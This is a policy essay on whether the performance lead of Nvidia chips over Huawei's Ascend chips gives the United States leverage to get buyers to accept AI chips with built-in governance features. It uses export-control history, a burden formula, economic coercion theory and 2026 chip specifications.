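# The performance lead of Western AI chips as leverage for governed chips

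## What governed chips are and why buyers need a reason to take them

An artificial intelligence (AI) accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the strongest ones since 2022. Since late 2023, officials and researchers have discussed loosening some of those restrictions by building governance features into the chips. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its other software that lets someone check or limit where or how the chip is used. A governed chip is one that comes with such features on the condition that the buyer keeps them working.

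Few buyers want a chip that somebody else can inspect or switch off. Proposals for governed chips therefore offer something in return, usually access to chips that the buyer could not otherwise get legally or in quantity. The offer is valuable only to the extent that those chips are better than what the buyer can get without conditions. American designs are currently ahead of Huawei's, which makes the offer look plausible, but people disagree about how large the lead is and how long it will last.

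### The chips and how to measure them

Training or running a model takes a huge number of multiplications and additions, most of which AI chips can do in parallel. Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips, others include AMD and Google, and most designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. HBM is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

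Chips are hard to compare because their arithmetic speed depends on the number format. A chip can handle a model's numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Longer formats are typically more accurate and shorter ones faster, as Qualcomm (2024) explains for its own processors, so a manufacturer can advertise a much higher speed by quoting a shorter format. US export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. A chip that runs twice as fast in a format half as long has the same TPP in both.

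Analysts often convert TPP into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published by rebuilding.tech, equates 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each. An H100 can therefore do roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

TPP doesn't measure memory. To write an answer, a model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly, and a fast processor can sit idle while the data arrives. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), measures how quickly the data arrives. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but is the better chip because its memory is larger and faster. Both measures are theoretical peaks, and the performance a buyer gets also depends on the software and the network between chips.

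### Export controls and the origin of the offer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has since October 2022 required licences to ship AI chips above set performance levels to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter also needs a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is based elsewhere. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now decides case by case on exports to China of chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and still presumes refusal above those limits.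 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies based in the embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American customers.

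These controls are blunt, as BIS has indirectly acknowledged. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the government can reliably tell who holds it, so the rules have to cover whole countries and their neighbours. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), BIS asked for technical proposals that would stop buyers from combining controlled chips in the numbers needed to train very large models. It wrote that chips with such a limit "could then be exempted" from the controls. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that communicate freely with each other but exchange data with anything outside the set at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Secret keys in each chip would prove that it belonged to the set.

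Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed that hint into a proposed deal between chip firms and the government in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They called for "advance export market commitments", modeled on the contracts by which governments guarantee a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. A chip firm would build a specified set of security features, and in return the Commerce Department would make commitments about future access to export markets. It might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to relax the presumption of refusal for lower-risk customers in China. The three thought leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to do the engineering.

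Ten days later RAND, a research institute, published an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle repeats BIS's question almost word for word: "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified" under the two control numbers that cover AI chips. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces the abstract. Kulp and colleagues discuss two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips, and devote much of the paper to how an attacker might defeat them and how to protect them.

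Later versions changed the terms. CNAS's December 2024 working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of features that would shield a chip from *new* restrictions. Burga went further and drafted a rule that would cut the annual allowance of licence-free chips for firms in less trusted countries from 1,700 H100-equivalents to 200, but keep the higher limit for chips certified as secure. The allowance came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, so the draft no longer has a rule to amend, though its mechanism could be attached to another quota.

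Burga also rules out using the bargain to send more chips to China or Russia, arguing that a state could eventually defeat any mechanism. Aarne, Fist and Withers were willing to consider some Chinese customers. The choice of customers greatly affects how large a lead the offer needs. A cloud company in Malaysia and an AI developer in Shenzhen face different prices, legal risks and domestic suppliers, so they could reasonably respond differently to the same offer.

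### What the features do

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A cheater can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. They could have another machine near the server answer instead, but it would need the secret key stored in the chip, and Burga expects that extracting keys from thousands of chips would be very hard. Taking the chip offline is easy, but the authorities would then have a reason to investigate. The check only locates a chip to within an area tens to hundreds of miles across.

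Attestation is a way to prove what software a chip is running. The hardware signs a record of its firmware and software with a key that the chip's owner cannot access, and an outside party checks the signature. Attestation could be combined with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, to support claims such as how much computing a training run used, without exposing the code or data. Google already checks remotely that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised.

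An operating licence is a key that the chip needs to keep working. In the January 2024 CNAS design, the manufacturer or a regulator renews it periodically. In the December version, called offline licensing, the licence runs down as the chip performs operations. Once the chip has done the authorised amount of work, it slows or stops until its owner gets another licence. Bandwidth limits like the one in BIS's example also restrict the chip directly.

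These are a small part of what engineers have considered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Location verification tells the seller's government roughly where a chip is. An operating licence gives its issuer the power to shut down a data centre, so the buyer has to trust that issuer for as long as it wants to use the chip. I expect foreign governments to mind operating licences far more than location verification.

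None of this is yet secure against a determined attacker. CNAS concedes that designers of commercial security hardware do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

### Why buyers can look elsewhere

The standard warning is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government officials. Buyers could get encryption without a back door elsewhere, and hardly anyone outside government adopted it. The CNAS working paper treats Clipper as an example of bad design and contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which protects the customer. The criticism of the design is fair, but the availability of substitutes probably hurt adoption as much.

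Buyers of AI chips have three ungoverned alternatives, meaning chips without governance features or conditions. They can buy Huawei's Ascend chips, keep running legacy chips that Nvidia and others sold before governance features existed, or turn to the grey market, which is trade outside authorised channels and includes smuggling. CSIS reports analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips deliberately weakened for export have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

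Governance features act like a tax on the chips that carry them, which gives buyers a reason to switch unless every AI chip in the world has the same features. Aarne, Fist and Withers point out that a few allied countries host the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so those countries could put the features into every cutting-edge product. An agreement among them would not reach Huawei's factories in China or the chips already in data centres. Burga makes a similar complaint about blanket export bans, which he thinks push demand towards foreign suppliers and encourage firms to design American parts out of their products.

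Congress may impose some version of the features without offering buyers anything. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Negotiators were still working on it as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and location pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's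 Doubts* (2026). Even if exporters have to include the features, customers can still decline to buy, so they will still compare governed chips with ungoverned ones.

### The argument in five steps

The case for using the performance lead as leverage runs like this:

1. Buyers dislike governance features. The share of a chip's value that a buyer feels it loses to them, through cost, risk or lost privacy, is the governance burden.
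2. A buyer will accept the burden if the governed chip is clearly better than its outside option, which is the best thing it can do if it refuses.
3. Western chips are clearly better than the ungoverned alternatives now.
4. That lead may shrink.
5. So the features must be in place before it does.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, although the burden may not be the same for every customer. Attestation can protect a customer's own models from theft, and some customers may pay for that. Burga cites an exemption that BIS created in 2016 for exporting sensitive data under strong encryption. The big American cloud companies now advertise that they meet its standard.

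Premise 3 doesn't specify how to compare chips. A chip can be far better than its rival one for one and still offer little leverage if the buyer can get plenty of the rival and has cheap electricity to run it. A chip can also offer a lot of leverage when the rival is adequate but nobody can buy enough of it.

Besides a shrinking lead, the step from 4 to 5 assumes that the features take long enough to build that waiting would be harmful, and that sellers cannot easily add them later. Aarne, Fist and Withers give some reason to doubt the second assumption. They think firmware updates could put an early form of operating licence on exported chips in the short term. They also note that a government need not use the features as soon as they exist, which reduces the downside of installing them early.

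Delay weakens the leverage even if Huawei makes no progress, because a buyer that turns down governed chips can keep using every ungoverned chip it acquired in the meantime. The conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for selling H200s to China cover supply, customer screening and laboratory tests of performance, but they do not require a governance feature in the chip. Any H200 that reaches China on those terms will still be there, ungoverned, when someone offers governed chips.

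## How a performance lead becomes bargaining power

A company that turns down a governed chip must still get computing power elsewhere. The burden it will accept to use the governed chip therefore depends on how much worse off it would be with the alternative, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that burden.

### The largest burden a buyer will bear

Let r be the governed chip's performance per dollar divided by the outside option's. If r is 2, a dollar spent on governed chips buys twice as much computing as a dollar spent on the alternative. Let b be the governance burden, as a share of the chip's value. A dollar of governed chips is then worth r × (1 − b) to the buyer, and a dollar of the alternative is worth 1. The buyer comes out ahead with the governed chip as long as r × (1 − b) is greater than 1, so the largest burden it will bear is

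b = 1 − 1/r

The buyer will give up as much as half of the chip's value if r is 2, and nothing if r is 1, because the two chips are then equally good value.

The ceiling b drops faster as the lead r shrinks. It falls only from 90 percent to 80 when r goes from 10 to 5, but from 50 percent to 33 when r goes from 2 to 1.5, and it reaches zero when r is 1. A seller could lose half of a very large lead without buyers behaving much differently, so their behaviour gives little early warning that the lead is shrinking.

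Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published figures in September 2026 that allow a worked example. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and peaks at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, peaks at 2 quadrillion, and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000. On paper, the B300 therefore provides 0.34 trillion operations a second per dollar and the Ascend 0.10, which makes r about 3.4 and b about 71 percent. A buyer who needs arithmetic speed would get more per dollar from a governed B300 than from an Ascend, even if the governance features reduced the B300's value by two-thirds.

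The result is very different for memory bandwidth. The B300 moves 8,000 GB/s and the 950DT 4,000 GB/s, so at these prices both provide 0.2 GB/s per dollar, which makes r equal to 1 and b equal to zero.

Which figure applies depends on the buyer's workload. A model first processes the user's prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic, and then writes its answer, which mostly takes memory bandwidth. A company that gives its model long documents and wants short answers is closer to the 71 percent case, and one that generates long answers is closer to zero. A buyer with both kinds of work could also use governed chips for the prompts and Ascends for the answers, which would leave the seller with leverage over only part of the buyer's spending.

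Both results rest on the assumed Ascend price, because there is no authoritative price for the 950DT. Other prices change them a lot:

| Price of an Ascend 950DT | r, arithmetic | Largest burden | r, memory bandwidth | Largest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.7 | 41% | 0.5 | none |
| $15,000 | 2.5 | 60% | 0.75 | none |
| $20,000 (assumed) | 3.4 | 71% | 1.0 | none |
| $30,000 | 5.1 | 80% | 1.5 | 33% |

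If the Ascend sold for about $5,900, it would also match the B300 on arithmetic per dollar. A discount from Huawei or a subsidy from Beijing could therefore reduce the leverage even if the chip did not improve.

The purchase price also leaves out each chip's share of a building, a network and a power supply, and these costs favour the chip that does more work. If they add $10,000 to the cost of either chip, r on arithmetic rises to about 4 and r on bandwidth rises from 1 to 1.2, which gives a largest burden of 17 percent. (The B300 probably draws more power, so its overhead is probably higher than this equal split assumes.) Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's real advantage to be wider than the specifications suggest, because its more mature software keeps its chips busier. If Huawei's software got only 80 percent as much out of the same bandwidth, r would be 1.25 and the buyer would bear a burden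 of 20 percent. An r of 1 on bandwidth therefore probably understates the leverage, though nobody has good measurements of how much.

### Scarce alternatives

The formula assumes that a buyer who refuses can spend its whole budget on the alternative. This is a poor assumption for Ascend chips because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

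If a buyer can get only a fraction s of the alternative chips it wants, refusing is worth s instead of 1, and the largest burden it would accept rises to 1 − s/r. In the bandwidth case, where r is 1, a buyer that can get a quarter of the Ascends it needs would accept a burden of up to 75 percent, even though the two chips are equally good value. This assumes that the unspent money is worthless, so 75 percent is too high for a buyer with other uses for its cash. The estimate is more accurate for an AI company that is racing its competitors and already buys every chip it can find.

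Governed chips can be scarce too, especially if Washington rations them with quotas. Then the buyer may want both kinds. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, by the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), models a company in this position, using the example of the United States pushing a small European country to give up Huawei's network equipment. The company can use an American input and a rival input side by side, up to a fixed capacity for each, and it complies with an American demand only if complying is at least as profitable as refusing.

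To apply that model to chips, suppose a cloud company earns $10 million a year from governed chips and $3 million from Ascends. If Washington only asks the company to keep the governance features working, refusing costs $10 million, so the company will tolerate a burden of up to $10 million. The Ascends make no difference, because the company would run them either way. If Washington also asks the company to give up its Ascends, complying costs $3 million from the start, so the company will tolerate only $7 million of further burden. Demanding exclusivity therefore leaves Washington less leverage to require stronger governance features.

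The governed-chip proposals so far do not ask buyers to give up Huawei chips. That seems sensible while both kinds of chip are in short supply, but the result depends on the fixed capacities. Once a buyer can replace its governed chips with more Ascends, 1 − 1/r applies again.

### When a slower chip is good enough

The formula also assumes that the buyer can always use more computing power. A frontier AI developer more or less can, by doing larger training runs or more experiments. But most companies want a particular job done, and once a chip does that job, a better one is worth only the money it saves.

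Suppose a hospital group wants software to transcribe consultations. The service is worth $100 million to it over the life of the chips, and $4 million of Ascends would be enough to run it. If r is 3.4, governed chips would do the same work for about $1.2 million. That saves $2.8 million, so the group will refuse governed chips if it thinks the features would reduce the value of the service by more than 2.8 percent. A small chance of a foreign government shutting the system down could easily reduce it by more than that. In general, a buyer with a fixed job will accept a percentage loss in the job's value of at most (1 − 1/r) multiplied by the cost of the alternative chips as a percentage of that value. Here that is 71 percent of 4 percent.

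So the same lead can produce a ceiling of 71 percent for one customer and under 3 percent for another. The exception is a job the alternative cannot do at all. A live voice assistant has to reply within about a second, and if an Ascend system is too slow for that, no quantity of cheap Ascends will help. The seller then has very large leverage over that customer, but loses most of it as soon as a Huawei chip is fast enough.

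Some evidence suggests that weaker chips can be good enough even for demanding work. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how the Chinese company Tencent used H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time, for its Hunyuan-Large model. They argue that Tencent made up for the slower hardware with software and modelling techniques, and that such gains have eroded the advantage that export controls were meant to protect. This is one model from one company, and the H20 is an Nvidia chip with strong memory bandwidth and mature software, so the case is weak evidence about whether Tencent could have done the same on Ascends. It does suggest that a weakened Western chip sold without conditions can compete with a governed one, and the US government decides whether such chips can be sold.

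The threshold also changes over time. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that buyers without high-end chips have an incentive to find ways to use larger quantities of lower-grade ones. They also expect training a model to a given standard to take less and cheaper computing each year. That helps the hospital group, whose job stays the same, much more than it helps a frontier developer, which has to meet a rising standard while its competitors benefit from the same improvements.

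### One maker without the features

The relevant competitor may be another Western chipmaker rather than Huawei. If Nvidia installed governance features and AMD did not, a buyer would compare a governed Nvidia chip with an ungoverned AMD chip. If the Nvidia chip gave 10 percent more performance per dollar, r would be 1.1 and the largest burden about 9 percent, however far behind Huawei was. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and either could be the ungoverned competitor instead. A company that left the features out would have a good chance of winning customers from those that included them, so companies would probably abandon a voluntary scheme.

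In the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a country's power over others increases disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. The paper describes the difference between controlling 95 percent and 85 percent as large, because the extra 10 percent gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. (Uncontrolled supply triples, from 5 percent to 15.) AMD chips without the governance features could easily supply that extra 10 percent, and they would be far better than Huawei's Ascend chips.

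If BIS made governance features a condition of every export licence, no American company could undercut another by leaving them out. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales to China don't require these features, so BIS's own licences can give buyers an alternative to governed chips.

Allied countries would have to apply the same condition to any rival chips their companies made. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses as a precedent for controls on AI. More recently, after the United States restricted its own sales of chipmaking equipment without such coordination, exports from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose.

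### What the theory of economic pressure adds

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman called the power that comes from being able to interrupt trade the "influence effect". Its strength depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade, and on how long and painful it would be to replace the lost partner. One of his main examples was Germany in the 1930s, which bought farm goods from south-eastern Europe for more than world prices and so became a customer those countries could not easily replace.

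The burden formula includes the performance gain but omits the time and difficulty of switching. A company that has written its software for Nvidia chips cannot move to Ascend chips overnight, so its outside option is worse in the first year than in the third. Leverage is therefore strongest over existing customers who need more chips soon, and weaker over a company building its first data centre, which can start with either system.

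The United States cannot count on trade in general to support its offer. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power comes largely from financial services, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the supply to a country. They also estimate that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. Advanced AI chips would be an unusual manufactured product, because they would give the American side power comparable to its power in finance.

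*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why finance works so well as leverage. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut someone off from it (the chokepoint effect). The paper's main case is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. The United States and the European Union used it to collect data on financial flows and to exclude countries from the financial system. If they had only been able to close their own markets, their targets could have found other financial partners.

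Governance features would turn AI chips into a similar hub. Location verification corresponds to the panopticon effect, and an operating licence corresponds to the chokepoint effect. At present the American government has neither once a chip is sold.

Farrell and Newman think a government needs suitable laws and agencies, as well as a hub, to gain leverage. The United States collected enormous amounts of information from American internet companies, but it had no legal way to make them cut off other countries. BIS already has legal authority over exports, which is an advantage for governed chips. But a law that lets BIS refuse a sale might not let it disable a working data centre abroad, so an operating licence would probably need new legislation.

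Farrell and Newman also caution that the international oil market is too diversified to have a single point of control, so no government can use it like SWIFT. Countries stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and pressure makes them look for a way out. Farrell and Newman's example is the American decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its suppliers. This appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and build up its own manufacturing.

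### How buyers' governments respond

The formula treats the alternative's quality as fixed, but a government that expects pressure can improve it. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the powerful country gains from widening the gap between what others get if they comply and what they get if they refuse. Other governments try to narrow it by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting purchases of the foreign product. In the terms used here, they push r towards 1. Based on the table above, a subsidy that cut the price of an Ascend from $20,000 to $10,000 would reduce the largest burden on arithmetic from 71 percent to 41 percent.

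The economists work through a simple version of the model in which a payment system becomes more useful as more people join it. Every country abandons the dominant system for its own, and every country is worse off than if nobody had applied pressure or prepared for it. They describe that result as stark and illustrative, and real governments would be slower and more selective. But AI chips have a somewhat similar feature. Epoch AI describes how AI companies expose faults and bottlenecks in Nvidia's software, which Nvidia then fixes, and it thinks Chinese AI companies could start to do the same for Huawei. If so, each customer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips makes them slightly better for the next one.

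The *Targets* paper by Clayton and colleagues compares pressing companies with pressing their government. A company that gives up the rival technology considers only its own costs and ignores that this makes the technology less useful to everyone else. The powerful country can therefore get more out of many companies separately than the effect on their country as a whole would justify. A government would notice the wider effect, but it can also trade across industries, for example by accepting conditions that its telecoms companies dislike because its banks need American chips.

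Washington can offer governed chips to each data-centre operator or offer a national quota to a country such as Malaysia. Offers to operators take advantage of their indifference to Huawei's software. A national quota gives Washington one partner that can enforce the terms on every operator. In China this choice hardly exists, because the government can stop companies from buying chips they want.

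A seller can also strengthen its position by limiting what it may do later. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues find that a powerful country gains from a binding commitment to restrain itself, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. A buyer who accepts location checks has to worry that a later firmware update will add an operating licence, and will count that risk as part of the burden today. Buyers might therefore resist a chip less if it physically cannot accept such an update than if they have only a promise that none will come. The drawback is that Washington could not add the licence if it later decided it needed one.

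According to Ansari's summary, *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon et al., 2026) uses a game-theoretic model and finds that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. Controls work best when the government calibrates enforcement and keeps compliance costs manageable for companies. The model does not establish how strict is too strict for AI chips in 2026, but it supports Burga's objection to blanket bans and therefore the case for governed chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar case for a treaty that would use access to the best chips as both an incentive and a penalty. He argues that current controls cut China off, whereas the treaty would offer a way to loosen them in return for verifiable assurances.

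Belfield adds that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. A buyer who refuses one generation also has to consider later ones, so the prospect of future sales adds to the leverage. How much it adds depends on whether the buyer expects the lead to last. A Chinese company that expects good Ascend chips in 2030 may put up with worse ones until then.

### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers went through something similar. In the late 1990s, Congress investigated whether two of them, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while the companies were looking into failed launches. It then moved commercial communications satellites to the State Department's list of controlled military goods, effective March 1999. The export rules for that list, known as ITAR, also cover foreign products that contain listed American parts, so a European satellite with one such part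 needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without those parts. It sold them as "ITAR-free", and Chinese operators bought several and launched them on China's Long March rockets. Some customers outside China bought them too, partly because Chinese launches were cheap. Analysts of chip controls call this "design-out", or replacing American components so that American rules no longer apply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an October 2024 CSIS report by Jack Whitney, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch, who warn that Chinese chip companies are responding in the same way.

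According to a commonly quoted figure, American companies held 83 percent of the commercial satellite market on average before 1999 and about 50 percent by the mid-2000s. The companies blamed the export rules for much of the fall, but the figures can't show how much the rules caused, because other things affected the market too. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut orders for new satellites, and a weak euro made European ones cheaper. The whole market was also perhaps two dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts could shift the shares by several points. The effect of the rules is clearest for Chinese customers, to whom American companies could no longer sell in practice, but those customers were too small a part of the market to account for the whole decline. American companies very likely lost some sales elsewhere as well, because of delays and uncertainty over licences, but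 there is no reliable figure for how many.

By this formula, even a modest burden could have mattered for American satellites. European manufacturers could already build satellites of similar quality in 1999, so r was probably not far above 1. If American satellites were 10 percent better value, customers would have accepted a burden of about 9 percent, and months of delay on a project with a fixed launch date could impose a burden that large. The rules also gave buyers nothing in return. An AI chip with a large lead and an inducement attached is in a much stronger position, so the satellite case is a better guide to what happens after a lead has narrowed.

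Satellites are still a closer comparison than encryption, the other American export control that people often cite as a failure. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts how the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition but had largely given up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source software. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but satellites and AI chips need factories and specialised parts, so an alternative takes years to appear.

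A substitute may itself depend on the country it is meant to avoid. In 2013 the State Department reached a settlement with Aeroflex, an American component maker that had exported controlled parts without the right licences. Some had ended up in Thales Alenia Space satellites that were supposedly free of parts controlled under ITAR, the US arms export rules, and the company stopped offering them. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a similar weakness. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that it contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Congress relaxed the satellite rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's list the following year. By then, European manufacturers had spent more than a decade with the chance to win customers.

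## How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's in 2026

At the end of 2026, a buyer might consider three Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, and the newer 950PR and 950DT. Nvidia's main product is the B300, and it planned to start shipping the successor, Rubin, in the second half of the year. A B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as a 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. The gap measured on real models has mostly been close to twofold.

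### The chips on paper

The speeds below are theoretical peaks in quadrillions of operations a second. One terabyte per second (TB/s) is 1,000 GB/s. Most figures come from Epoch AI. The H100's price comes from a weak source, besthub.dev's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown*, and the 950DT's price is an assumption by Epoch AI.

| Chip | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Manufacturing process | Price |
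|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 7 nm class | no reliable figure |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | no reliable figure |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | about $20,000 (assumed) |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 (16-bit), 2 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | $30,000–40,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 (16-bit), 2 (8-bit) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | no reliable figure |
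| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 (8-bit), 9 (4-bit) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | no reliable figure |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | about $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 35 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | TSMC N3P, 3 nm class | no reliable figure |

Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950 as roughly half an H100 and concludes that Huawei is about four years behind, because the H100 first shipped in 2022. This compares 8-bit speeds. The H100 has no faster 4-bit mode, so a 950 working in 4 bits does about as many operations a second as an H100 working in 8. That helps a buyer only if its model stays accurate with 4-bit numbers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with some layers in 4 bits and others in 8, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, published by the chip research firm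 SemiAnalysis.

Huawei's newer 950 chip has a lower total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, than its 910C, at about 8,000 compared with about 12,800. But the 950 is about 25 percent faster than the 910C on an 8-bit model and 2.5 times as fast on a 4-bit model, because the 910C has no 8-bit mode and so gains no speed when a model uses shorter numbers.

US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei depends on SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's N+3 manufacturing process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Huawei could not simply make up the difference with a bigger chip. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, but the 950's are only about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because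 a large die is more likely to contain a defect, especially on SMIC's less mature process.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) led Huawei to split the 950 into two products with the same processor. The 950PR probably uses memory closer to the cheaper kind in phones and laptops, which gives it half the 910C's bandwidth. Huawei sells it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and keeps its HBM for the 950DT.

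Customers may get less than these headline figures. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that the 950 comes in many variants because Huawei sorts processors and memory by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. The Atlas 350 card, which contains a 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to TrendForce. Huawei never published chip-level specifications for the older 910B. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses an outside estimate of the 910B's speed, with a margin of 6 percent either way.

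Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic and has twice the memory bandwidth. But it also costs about twice as much, so per dollar it is about 3.4 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic and has about the same memory bandwidth.

Rubin will probably end the tie on bandwidth per dollar. If Huawei charges $20,000 for 4 TB/s, Rubin's 22 TB/s would be worse value only if it cost more than $110,000. The H200 has a much smaller lead over Huawei than Nvidia's newer chips do. It does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950DT, but has only 20 percent more bandwidth and slightly less memory.

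### Large systems of weaker chips

AI companies rarely use one chip at a time, so Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker individual chips by linking more of them. Huawei and Nvidia both build scale-up domains, which are groups of chips connected fast enough to work almost like one machine. Nvidia's usual domain is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks.

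SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The CloudMatrix does 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, almost twice as many as the Nvidia rack, and has 3.6 times as much memory and 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth. Each Ascend chip has only about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but the CloudMatrix uses five times as many chips.

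Two Nvidia racks can match the CloudMatrix's arithmetic speed, so Huawei's larger group of connected chips helps only if the work needs fast communication between more than 72 chips. Each Nvidia chip can send data at 0.9 TB/s within its rack but only 0.1 TB/s between racks. Each CloudMatrix chip can send data at 0.4 TB/s across all 384 chips.

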